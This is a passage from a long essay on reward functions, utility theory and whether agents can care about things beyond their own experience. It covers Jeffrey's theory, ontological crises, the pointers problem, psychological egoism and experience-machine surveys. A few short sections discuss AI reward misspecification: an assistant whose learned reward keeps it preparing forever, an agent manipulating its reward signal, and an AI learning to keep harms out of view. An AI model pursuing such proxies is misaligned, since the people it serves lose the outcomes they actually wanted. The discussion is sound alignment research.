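where t is a single step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 on everything that comes after it. The fifth axiom means that putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

Some sensible goals can't be expressed by giving each action a fixed reward. Suppose a forester wants her robot to thin the north and south sides of a wood over two winters, one side each winter, in either order. In the second winter, thinning the side not yet thinned should get the higher reward. No fixed pair of rewards for "thin north" and "thin south" can ensure this, because the right choice depends on which side the robot thinned first. The usual remedy is to include a record of the earlier work in the robot's description of its situation, so that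 thinning the north side again counts as a different step from thinning it the first time.

A goal with a constraint can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected profit from any plan whose expected safety score is at least zero:

| Plan | Expected profit | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
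| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 0 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B is not safe enough. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, since both tosses meet the constraint and the toss with B is more profitable. Mixing each plan with C reverses the firm's preference, so no reward function of this kind can represent its goal. One could also take this as a criticism of the goal, since the firm is willing to risk running the unsafe plan B only because the coin might have landed on C.

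In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object mainly to completeness and independence. They suggest that there may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Using a single number for reward forces the designer to compare them anyway. Independence rules out attitudes to risk like those in Allais's example. They conclude only that researchers should know what they give up by using rewards and be open to other ways of describing goals, not that they should abandon rewards.

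Whether rewards can represent the woman's goal also depends on who observes the history. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations and rewards provided by a designer, who may observe more. If the woman computed her own rewards, any two futures that looked the same to her until her death would have the same total reward, whatever happened to the wood afterwards. Her rewards therefore could not represent her preference for a standing wood. A designer who also observed the wood a century later could provide rewards that represent it.

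### When a learned reward confuses means with ends

Designers often try to learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this can go badly wrong. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether she would like more vegetables or a healthier ice cream.

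A common method for learning a reward function shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and assumes their answers depend only on the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function, given enough data.

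The festival has the same structure as the paper's main example and shows why this matters. Suppose an assistant learns a reward function that is 90% true reward and 10% value, measured relative to an ordinary day. A preparation day then scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, the festival scores about 20, and an ordinary day scores 0. Preparing forever earns 0.96 a day, while the full cycle earns about 0.21, so the assistant never lets the festival begin. By the villagers' standard, every day is then worth −1, the worst average possible.

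The theorem about slight confusion covers only this simple three-state case, and real errors are unlikely to be a neat mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues still expect similar failures wherever the best situations are hard to return to and an agent can easily remain in an unpleasant situation that is useful only as a step towards them.

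## What can a utility function be about?

If a utility function's inputs describe two futures identically, it assigns them the same number, however much they differ in other ways. This is why rewards that the woman computed from her own observations could not represent her preference that the wood remain standing.

The four axioms don't specify what a utility function takes as input. The table lists five possible inputs, each with a preference that a utility function of that input can express and one that it cannot.

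| Input | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot of the world at one time | The wood is standing in a hundred years | Nobody broke the promise never to fell it |
| A whole world history | Nobody ever broke the promise | Of two patients in a hospital, I am the one whose operation is over |
| An interaction history | I answer every letter I receive | The wood survives after my last observation |
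| A stream of experiences | My old age is free of pain | My friend is not secretly betraying me |
| A proposition | The wood survives, whatever else happens | My father, who I am certain is dead, is alive to see it |

A snapshot of a replanted wood is the same as one of an untouched wood unless someone adds a note about the past, such as "standing, promise kept", which makes the snapshot a partial history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar device for an act that involves lying, where the lie counts as a feature of every possible outcome of the act.

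A whole history records everything that happens, but not which person in it is the agent. Suppose two patients wake up with amnesia, and both know that one of them had her operation yesterday and the other will have hers today. Each hopes that she is the one who had it yesterday. The history of the hospital is the same whichever patient she is, so a utility function can express her hope only if it takes her place in that history as an input, along with the history itself.

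A utility function is *world-based* if its value can depend on facts the agent never observes, and *observation-based* if its value depends only on what the agent perceives or feels. A function of experiences has to be observation-based. If the agent never discovers the friend's betrayal and it never changes how the friend behaves, the agent has the same experiences as they would with a loyal friend.

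It is easy to overstate the limits of an interaction history. Suppose the woman scores each history by how well she expects the wood to do, given that history. A history in which she signs for the trust and learns nothing more gets 0.67, and one in which she signs for the family gets 0.69, so she signs the same will as before. In general, if u is a function of the world history w, one can define a function of the interaction history h:

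û(h) = E[u(w) | h]

Averaging û over the histories that a plan might produce gives the plan's expected u, so the two functions rank all her plans alike. But û depends on her beliefs. It gives the same number to a future in which the wood survives and one in which it doesn't, if both follow the same interaction history. If she later decides that her whole way of estimating the trust's chances was wrong, she needs the original u to calculate new scores.

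### Giving values to propositions

Making outcomes more detailed causes a problem for Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. If one consequence is "the wood survives even though timber prices are high", some act must produce it in a state where timber prices are low, which is impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of an act that makes a coin flip control whether there is a nuclear attack. The agent has to rank such acts even if she is certain that nobody could perform them.

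The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this by dropping the division between acts, states and consequences. In his theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised in the 1960s, an agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions. "Timber prices will stay low", "I will sign for the trust" and "the wood will survive" are all propositions, and each has a probability and a value. A proposition can be thought of as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), for example, treats the outcome of the Eiffel Tower being in Rome as the set of all fully specific worlds in which it is there, however else those worlds differ.

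Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why one might want to do without ultimate outcomes. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. But its value depends on how likely one is to get cramp, and the value of swimming with cramp depends on how likely one is to drown. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as ultimate outcomes, but nobody can list everything that is true in one.

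Jeffrey's theory instead uses an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the wood could be standing in a century because people left it alone, which has a probability of 0.45 and a value of 10, or because they felled and replanted it, which has a probability of 0.15 and a value of 4. The value of "the wood is standing" is then

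(0.45 × 10 + 0.15 × 4) / 0.6 = 8.5

The woman can divide these possibilities further without changing the answer. Suppose "left alone" covers a 0.3 chance that the wood still has nightingales, with a value of 12, and a 0.15 chance that it doesn't, with a value of 6. Weighted by probability, these average to 10, so "the wood is standing" is still worth 8.5. Bolker's axioms assume that one can always divide a proposition again, so there are no ultimate outcomes.

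The main axiom, also called averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B if she prefers one to the other, and level with them if she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a weaker relative of independence that does not directly rule out the preferences in Allais's example. A further axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. She joins each with "or" to the same third proposition, which must be better or worse than they are, and the two are equally probable if the results are equally good. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition she uses. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

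Averaging also explains the last row of the table. If B had a probability of zero, "A or B" would have exactly the same value as A, even if she preferred A to B. The theory therefore leaves out propositions that the agent is certain are false. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein consider this an advantage, because the agent no longer has to rank impossibilities. But the woman may wish that her father were alive to see the wood, and the theory cannot represent that wish once she is certain he is dead.

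Preferences also determine less about a person's probabilities and values in this theory than in Savage's. Suppose she thinks the wood is equally likely to survive or not, gives survival a value of 1 and felling a value of −1, and cares about nothing else. She would rank every proposition the same way if she gave survival a probability of 0.75 and a value of 2/3, and felling a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2. Yet she would then be more confident that the wood will survive, and would dread the felling more. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks preferences are the only evidence about beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that we should not expect preferences to settle a person's probabilities, and that we can add conditions on her beliefs directly.

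A better-known objection concerns using Jeffrey's values to make decisions. Broome gives the example of a selfish person who plays a game with her twin. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the twins act alike. Then "I act nicely" has a value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But she cannot influence her twin, and she gets more by acting nastily whatever her twin does. Broome replies that the theory may still be right about which proposition would be better news. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein point out that one can also keep Jeffrey's propositions but use a decision rule based only on what an act causes.

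### Demski's case against utility functions

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to attack a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, her utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Demski accepts expected utility reasoning but thinks an agent can reject all three claims.

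Demski's objection from ontology concerns the list of things the agent takes to exist. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and the woman cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a procedure for finding beauty in them. She has no such procedure, and people cared about beauty long before anyone knew of quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. The woman infers both tables and quarks from her experience, and she can value either without translating one into the other.

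His objection from computability uses a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. One can write a history as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. But if every digit is 0, the program can never stop and output −10, because the next digit might be a 1. This simple preference therefore has no computable utility function over whole histories.

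An agent can still act on the preference if it assigns a probability to ever pressing the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they are 0.8 and −6. Pressing the button at once has a utility of 10, so the agent does that without having to evaluate an infinite history.

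Demski's replacement keeps probabilities, expected values and the requirement that they be consistent with each other, but it does not need a function that assigns a number to each complete world. He would ultimately replace Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for revising probabilities, including those of unproved mathematical claims, so that they are not too easy to exploit with bets. He admits that such an agent could put off pressing the button forever if waiting had some real benefit, while always believing that it would eventually do so.

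An agent can still care about unobserved things under all these changes. The button agent dislikes never pressing the button, even though it could not observe on any day that it never will. Likewise, the woman can understand the proposition "the wood is standing a century after my death", judge how likely it is, and value it. She doesn't need a complete description of the world in which it is true, or to be there to check.

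A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because Demski does not specify the language of the propositions or how observations should change their values. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Demski's way of handling them works only when the agent can calculate the relevant probabilities. If the day of the press depended on when a randomly chosen computer program stopped running, no procedure could calculate the chance of a press to any desired accuracy.

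### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A world-based utility function refers to things the agent believes exist, and she may be wrong about them. Suppose the woman wants the wood to have as many trees as possible, and a botanist tells her that its hundreds of aspens are stems growing from a single root system. She then has to decide whether she wanted many stems or many separate organisms.

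De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms at all, its goal has no clear meaning until it translates the goal into the new model. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

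An observation-based function avoids the crisis because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses this approach by maximising a reward signal. He finds the approach unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes a designer wants in the world. The agent may also manipulate the signal.

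De Blanc instead tries to translate the utility function. His agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the middle positions look alike. It then learns there are five positions. De Blanc looks for a way to match positions between the two models, in both directions, so that each model predicts as accurately as possible how the other will behave and what the agent will see. He measures the errors and has a program adjust the matches to reduce them.

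The best of ten runs gave these matches from the new corridor to the old one:

| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The utility of a new position is the average utility of the old positions that match it. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and the others keep 0, as one would hope. But if the agent had wanted to stand in old position 2, new position 2 would have a utility of 1 and new position 3 about 0.5, and it is not obvious that the agent's original goal supports those values. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

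Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove this difficulty. The woman can keep her old proposition "there are many trees" and its value, but she still has to decide how probable it is given what the botanist told her, and that depends on what she means by a tree.

Conversely, a person's values can change while her way of dividing up the world stays the same. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish family and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether people keep meat and dairy separate, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" That question can lead to a different meal from "Should I have something spicy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still values some aspects of her former religious life, and that these values persist in how she divides her options.

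In Jeffrey's theory, dividing "left alone" according to whether there are nightingales did not change the value of "the wood is standing". Aronowitz accepts that her argument does not apply to ideal agents. But people can consider only a few possibilities, so the divisions they use affect what they choose. If the woman only asks whether the wood will be standing or felled, she won't choose a will that protects the nightingales, even if she would care about them once someone mentioned them.

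Aronowitz considers the reply that these divisions merely reflect values that lie elsewhere. This is plausible for robots designed to trim a hedge maze, walk through it or clear its paths. The designer chooses what each robot represents to suit its goal, so the goal explains the division. Human divisions have other sources. When people watched videos and pressed a key at the start of each new event, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

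This supports the claim that the way people divide up possibilities does not simply follow their current goals. It is weaker evidence that these divisions are values, since Masha's question could just be a habit that affects her lunch. Aronowitz knows of no experiment that tests whether people's past values survive in these divisions.

### Caring about something in a model

Even an agent whose model and values never change may care about things that are hard to identify outside the model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the fact that people mostly care about latent variables, which are parts of a world model that a person infers but does not directly observe. For example, when you see a stranger smile, you may infer that she is happy, but you could be wrong.

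Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility depends on latent variables. The agent only has to calculate how its utility changes with the things its action affects, not the total. It can therefore value the happiness of people it will never meet or even think about. Its utility depends on how those people actually are, though it has to estimate that utility from what it has observed. If someone went missing ten years ago, you may hope that she is living happily somewhere, and that hope can be fulfilled without your ever finding out.

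It is hard to specify what the variables in an agent's model refer to. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. She doesn't just want to believe that they are happy, but there are no ghosts whose happiness could satisfy her. Trees are easier, because the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells it something about others. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

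This matters when one agent tries to help another. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when she sees a news photograph of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It has learned what makes her *think* a world is good. To do better, it needs to know what her concept of a killing refers to. The system may make bad predictions if it uses her model of the world, but her variables may not clearly correspond to anything in a better model of its own.

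She cares about the killings themselves rather than the variables in her head that represent them. She would not be satisfied if the system altered her model so that the variable for killings was always zero. The fact that she must represent the world in her mind to care about it is therefore not enough to show that only mental states can matter to her.

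## Can an agent care about anything other than its own experience?

There is an argument that an agent can aim only at its own experiences, because its mind is all it has to go on. Peter de Blanc, who rejects it, sets it out in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. It has three steps:

1. The outside world affects an agent's decisions only through the state of the agent's mind.
2. So what the agent's utility function evaluates must be a state of mind, not a state of the world.
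3. So when the agent chooses between options, it can compare only the experiences it expects to have.

If agents could care only about their own experience, every utility function would be observation-based. When someone says she would die to save other people, defenders of this view reply that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh losing the rest of her life.

Step 1 is true. Suppose lightning burned down the woman's wood an hour ago and nobody has told her. She signs the same will she would have signed if the wood were still standing, because her beliefs and desires are the same either way.

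### The present mind and the predicted one

The argument first goes wrong at step 2. The woman works out the expected utility of each will in her own mind on the day she signs, but the futures she predicts contain many things besides her own later self. If her utility function is observation-based, she works out, for example, that later self's pleasure minus its pain in each future. If it is world-based, she can count the trees in each future, also in her own mind and with the same information.

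De Blanc draws the mind that is calculating as a large box, and the minds it predicts as small boxes inside it. The argument depends on confusing the large box with the small ones. The numbers have to come from something in the woman's present mind, but they don't have to come from her predicted future mind.

The argument would also rule out caring about her own future experience. Tomorrow's toothache is no more in her mind today than the wood is, and she can only predict either. If things outside her present mind could not count, she would have no reason to see a dentist. A sceptic who accepts this and holds that only her state at this instant matters to her must also accept that she has no reason to choose anything, because no decision can change the state she is already in when she makes it.

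One commenter called de Blanc's reply a non sequitur, because showing that a utility function *could* have other inputs doesn't show that it does. An agent that cared only about the number of paperclips in its field of vision would be coherent. Another commenter answered that de Blanc was attacking one argument, which is that we can care only about our minds because we evaluate things with our minds. This seems right, but it leaves open the possibility that some agents, and perhaps all humans, care only about their own experiences for some other reason.

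### The stamp collector

In a well-known parable, a robot choosing between trinkets always does whatever will get it the most stamps. Some observers call it a stamp collector. Then they learn that a computer in its head controls it and knows about the world only through a few sensors. They decide that the robot can't be collecting stamps, since the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise the stamp count in its memory.

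Someone tests this by offering the robot a choice between one stamp and an increase of ten in its internal count without a stamp. It takes the stamp. The observers invent a quantity called "stampyness" and conclude that refusing the increase must give the robot more than ten units of it. The tester then offers an enormous increase, and the robot still takes the stamp. When it also refuses to have the count set to its maximum, the observers propose another hidden counter, which they say must go up when the robot chooses.

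The robot's program uses its sensors to build a model of the world, predicts how many stamps each action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest prediction. The program has no special access to the memory that holds its stamp count, so if it were trying to raise that count, it would have to predict how its actions would affect that hardware, just as it does for the stamps.

One could build a robot that tried to maximise its internal count, and that robot would have accepted the first offer to raise the count. So the observers' first hypothesis was reasonable, but the test refuted it. They then saved it by adding whatever quantity would fit the latest choice. This has the same fault as the utility function that Shah built for a twitching robot, because it can match any behaviour, but only after someone has seen it.

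### Butler and Feinberg on selfishness

The same dispute is much older than the mathematics of utility. Psychological egoism, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), holds that each person has only one ultimate aim, which is her own welfare. The version that matters here is hedonistic and says that everyone ultimately wants only her own pleasure. (An egoist with a broader idea of welfare could allow that people want some things they will never experience.)

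One argument for egoism is that all my motives are mine, so in acting on them I am always pursuing something for myself. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, agreed that love of a neighbour is as much one's own feeling as self-love is. But he argued that if this were enough to make an action selfish, no creature could act unselfishly, and we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from one who ruins himself for a friend. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, similarly argues that although a voluntary action always comes from the agent's own motives, whether it is selfish depends on what those motives aim at.

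Another argument starts from the observation that people usually feel pleased when they get what they want. Feinberg replies with the psychologist William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. He adds that getting what one wants often brings no pleasure at all. A desire is "satisfied" in one sense whenever its object comes about, while a person is satisfied in another sense only if she feels gratified. If the wood survives, the woman's desire will be satisfied in the first sense, even though she won't be there to feel anything.

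Butler thought that pleasure depends on wanting other things. Eating would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone if we had no appetite for food. Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed some piglets drowning in a muddy pool. He had the coach stopped and pulled them out. When the passenger asked how that was selfish, Lincoln said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg argues that saving the pigs would not have given Lincoln peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them.

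This is persuasive about Lincoln, but it doesn't hold for pleasure in general. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought Butler had overstated his case, because many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell come without any earlier desire. An agent could in principle want only these pleasures. A sceptic can also say that Lincoln just found the squealing unpleasant, as one might dislike a car alarm without caring about the car. Sidgwick offers a better test of that suggestion. The easiest way to stop feeling another's pain is often to think about something else, and people sometimes notice a selfish urge to do this alongside a quite different urge to help. Someone who wanted only to be rid of the feeling would do whichever was easier.

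Feinberg also tries to show that hedonistic egoism is self-defeating. If people want only satisfaction, and satisfaction comes from getting what they want, then they want only the satisfaction of wanting satisfaction, and so on forever. This argument works if "pleasure" means the gratification of a desire, but not if it means pleasant feelings of every kind, since a warm bath can be pleasant without a prior desire for it. Feinberg thinks the view that people want only pleasant feelings is coherent but plainly false. He doubts that the Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and attacked German tanks were seeking pleasant sensations.

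Hatred is as hard for the egoist to explain as kindness. Butler noticed that people will ruin themselves to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend, so if one motive is disinterested, the other is too. A man who spends his last savings to ensure that a rival's house is pulled down after they are both dead cares about something he won't experience, even though his motive isn't generous.

### The two pills

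Suppose your friend is dying. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died, and pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well and far away. His survival is worth 10 to you, and the comfort of believing that he is alive is worth 3. A world-based utility function might include both values, while an observation-based one includes only the comfort.

| | Friend | Your belief | World-based utility | Observation-based utility |
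|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | Lives | He is dead | 10 | 0 |
| Pill B | Dies | He is alive | 3 | 3 |

Pill A scores 10 and pill B scores 3 on the first, world-based function, while pill A scores 0 and pill B scores 3 on the second. You can care about the world and still count your own feelings, as long as they aren't the only thing you count. If the comfort were worth 12 to you instead of 3, you would take pill B even with the world-based function.

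The difference is clearer if pill A might fail. Suppose it cures your friend with probability p, and you will believe he is dead whether or not it works. With the world-based function, pill A is worth 10p and pill B is worth 3, so pill A is the better choice if p is above 0.3. With the observation-based function, pill A is worth 0 whatever p is, so a person who cared only about her own future experiences would have no reason to ask the doctor how well the cure works.

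One commenter objected that if the hallucinated friend in the original example is indistinguishable from the real one, he may be just as much of a person. That would complicate the case, but one can leave out the hallucinated conversations and keep the false belief. Another commenter suggested a harsher test, asking whether people would kill someone for $100 if they would then forget having done it and could never find out. Few people would say yes, but as others replied, saying no is also an easy way to look decent. Answers about the pills are similarly weak evidence of what people want, because nobody actually has to take one.

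### Does the satisfaction come first?

A sceptic can explain the choice of pill A without assuming that you care about the friend. Before the pill takes effect, you enjoy thinking of yourself as someone who saves a friend. If this enjoyment has utility g, the observation-based utility of pill A is g instead of 0, and you should choose it if g is greater than 3.

So a few seconds of satisfaction would have to be worth more than a lifetime of believing your friend is well. De Blanc finds this psychologically unrealistic. He suspects that brains add up pleasure and pain in something like tally marks and can't count very high, though he admits he has no good reference for this. In a commenter's more careful version, people enjoy the thought of being heroic *now*, rather than expecting an enormous burst of satisfaction later. If the moment comes, losing that picture of themselves seems more painful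 than dying.

The philosopher G. E. Moore had an answer to the first half of this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. Suppose he wants a glass of port. The idea of drinking it gives him some pleasure already, and that pleasure helps to cause his desire. But he can't be aiming at a pleasure he already has. He is aiming at the port. Moore allows that a pleasant thought may be among the causes of every desire, and denies that every desire is therefore for a pleasure. (He also argues that a desire for pleasure alone might as easily lead him to drink wormwood. This is weaker, since a hedonist can say that he wants the port as a means.)

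A third pill can separate the two possibilities. Pill C doesn't cure your friend, but it gives you the same glow as choosing pill A, then the same belief that he is dead, plus five dollars. Pill C is better than pill A if you are after the glow. But if the glow is only how the thought of curing him moves you to act, the five dollars is pill C's only benefit.

The sceptic can still use the second half of the commenter's defence and say that you would refuse pill C because choosing it would shatter your picture of yourself. If we designed a pill D that also removed the shame, the sceptic could find some new discomfort in choosing pill D. These hidden discomforts then play the same role as stampyness. They might exist, but the sceptic needs some way of detecting them other than the choice they are supposed to explain.

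None of this rules out self-deception, and Feinberg grants that an egoist can appeal to it without making a logical mistake. People who give to charity may want gratitude or self-esteem and hide this from themselves, and even an honest donor could be wrong about her motives. But showing that people always act from such motives, rather than often, would take a great deal of evidence, which Feinberg did not think anyone had. Arguments about pills can't provide that evidence either way, and psychologists have turned to experiments.

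### Evidence and what it is evidence of

A commenter on de Blanc's post makes a different objection, that any world-based utility function an agent can actually calculate is really a perception-based one. An agent can calculate only from its observations and memory, so it must reconstruct the world from what it has perceived before it can apply a world-based function.

This is partly right, since the woman could choose the same will by scoring interaction histories. But those scores estimate how well the wood will do, not how she will feel. Similarly, a mother can learn her child's temperature only from a thermometer. She could lower the reading by holding the thermometer under the cold tap, but she doesn't, because she wants the fever to fall and the reading is only her evidence of whether it has.

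If you confuse acting on your best estimate with trying to have a high estimate later, you may choose a different pill. Suppose pill A works 90% of the time. On the evidence you have when you choose, your friend's chance of surviving is 0.9 with pill A and 0 with pill B. If you act on these estimates, you choose pill A, which has an expected utility of 9, against 3 for pill B. Afterwards, your estimate of the chance that he is alive will be close to 0 if you chose pill A and close to 1 if you chose pill B. If your aim is to have a high estimate then, you choose pill B.

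Both procedures use only what is in your head when you choose. Limits on what an agent can observe make its estimates less reliable and may lead it to take the wrong pill. But they don't turn its concern for a friend into concern for its own future opinion of how he is doing.

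## Do people choose as if only their own experience mattered?

Someone who wanted only to feel good would choose whatever felt best, whether or not it was real. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, believing it was all really happening. Other people could have machines too, so you wouldn't have to stay outside to look after them. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

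Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. Dan Weijers gave the scenario to 79 first-year university students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), and 71% of participants refused. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

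Philosophers have mostly used these answers to argue about welfare, particularly whether pleasure is all that makes a life good for the person living it. The answers are also relevant to what people want, but people can refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to wanting a real life.

### Distrust of the machine

A person who cares only about pleasure will still refuse to enter the machine if she thinks it is likely enough to break. Suppose the pleasure in her ordinary life is worth 50, a life in a working machine is worth 100, and a life in a faulty one is worth −200. If the chance of a fault is q, the expected value of entering is 100(1 − q) − 200q = 100 − 300q. This is less than 50 when q is above one-sixth, so she would then refuse.

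Nozick's readers are supposed to set q at zero, but many don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 34% of the students who refused in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% seemed to add to the story, for example by calling the machine scary. In Weijers's version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9% of those who refused said that coming out would be depressing, which is a good reason for someone who cares only about her feelings. Even without all of these answers, at least 31 refusals remain, against 13 acceptances.

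In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in one of these ways, compared with 39% of other people.

Some answers that researchers count as mistakes are useful evidence here. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This is a direct answer to whether she cares about anything besides her own experience, though it misses the point if the question is which life would be better for her, and Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. She would not remember leaving her family once she was inside the machine, so she wasn't trying to avoid years of guilt. She might have been avoiding the distress of deciding to leave them, since people do give up long benefits to avoid brief unpleasantness, as when they stay away from the dentist.

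Hindriks and Douven tried to make the offer less strange by replacing the machine with a pill, and the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill also leaves people in the real world with their real friends, and only makes them feel better about it, so distrust of the machine may not account for the difference. Someone who cared a lot about reality could take the pill and refuse the machine. When the researchers offered a pill that improved people's abilities instead of their feelings, 89% accepted.

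### Leaving the machine

People often prefer to keep things as they are, even when they would not have chosen them from scratch. Psychologists call this status quo bias. Nozick's readers are outside the experience machine, so the bias favours refusing to plug in. In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested asking people to imagine that they were already inside.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American students in three groups of 24, and told each group something different about life outside the program.

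| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Someone who wanted only pleasure would | Someone who wanted only reality would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | Stay | Leave |
| No description | 54% | Have no clear reason either way | Leave |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | Leave | Leave |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13% with the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's test and attributes the difference to status quo bias. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because most people's real lives are much better than prison. The group who knew nothing about the life outside is a fairer comparison. In that group, 54% chose reality, which is still 30 points lower than in Weijers's test, although the students came from different universities and each of De Brigard's groups was small.

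The Monaco group is the most informative, because half of the students stayed even though the life outside was real and presumably more pleasant. Neither a desire for pleasure nor a desire for reality can explain this, so many of them must have wanted to keep the life they had. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives the same explanation, alongside risk aversion.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, draws a different conclusion from the same figures. Far more people stayed when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, so pleasure clearly mattered to them, but people can give a lot of weight to pleasure and still give some to reality.

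Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked 77 students about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16% who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

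Weijers tested intermediate versions to find what caused this difference of about 40 points. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change clearly corrects for status quo bias. Asking about a stranger may make people more impartial, but it also changes the question. A woman may want her own marriage to be real and still advise a stranger to choose whichever life he would enjoy more.

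### Losing the people one knows

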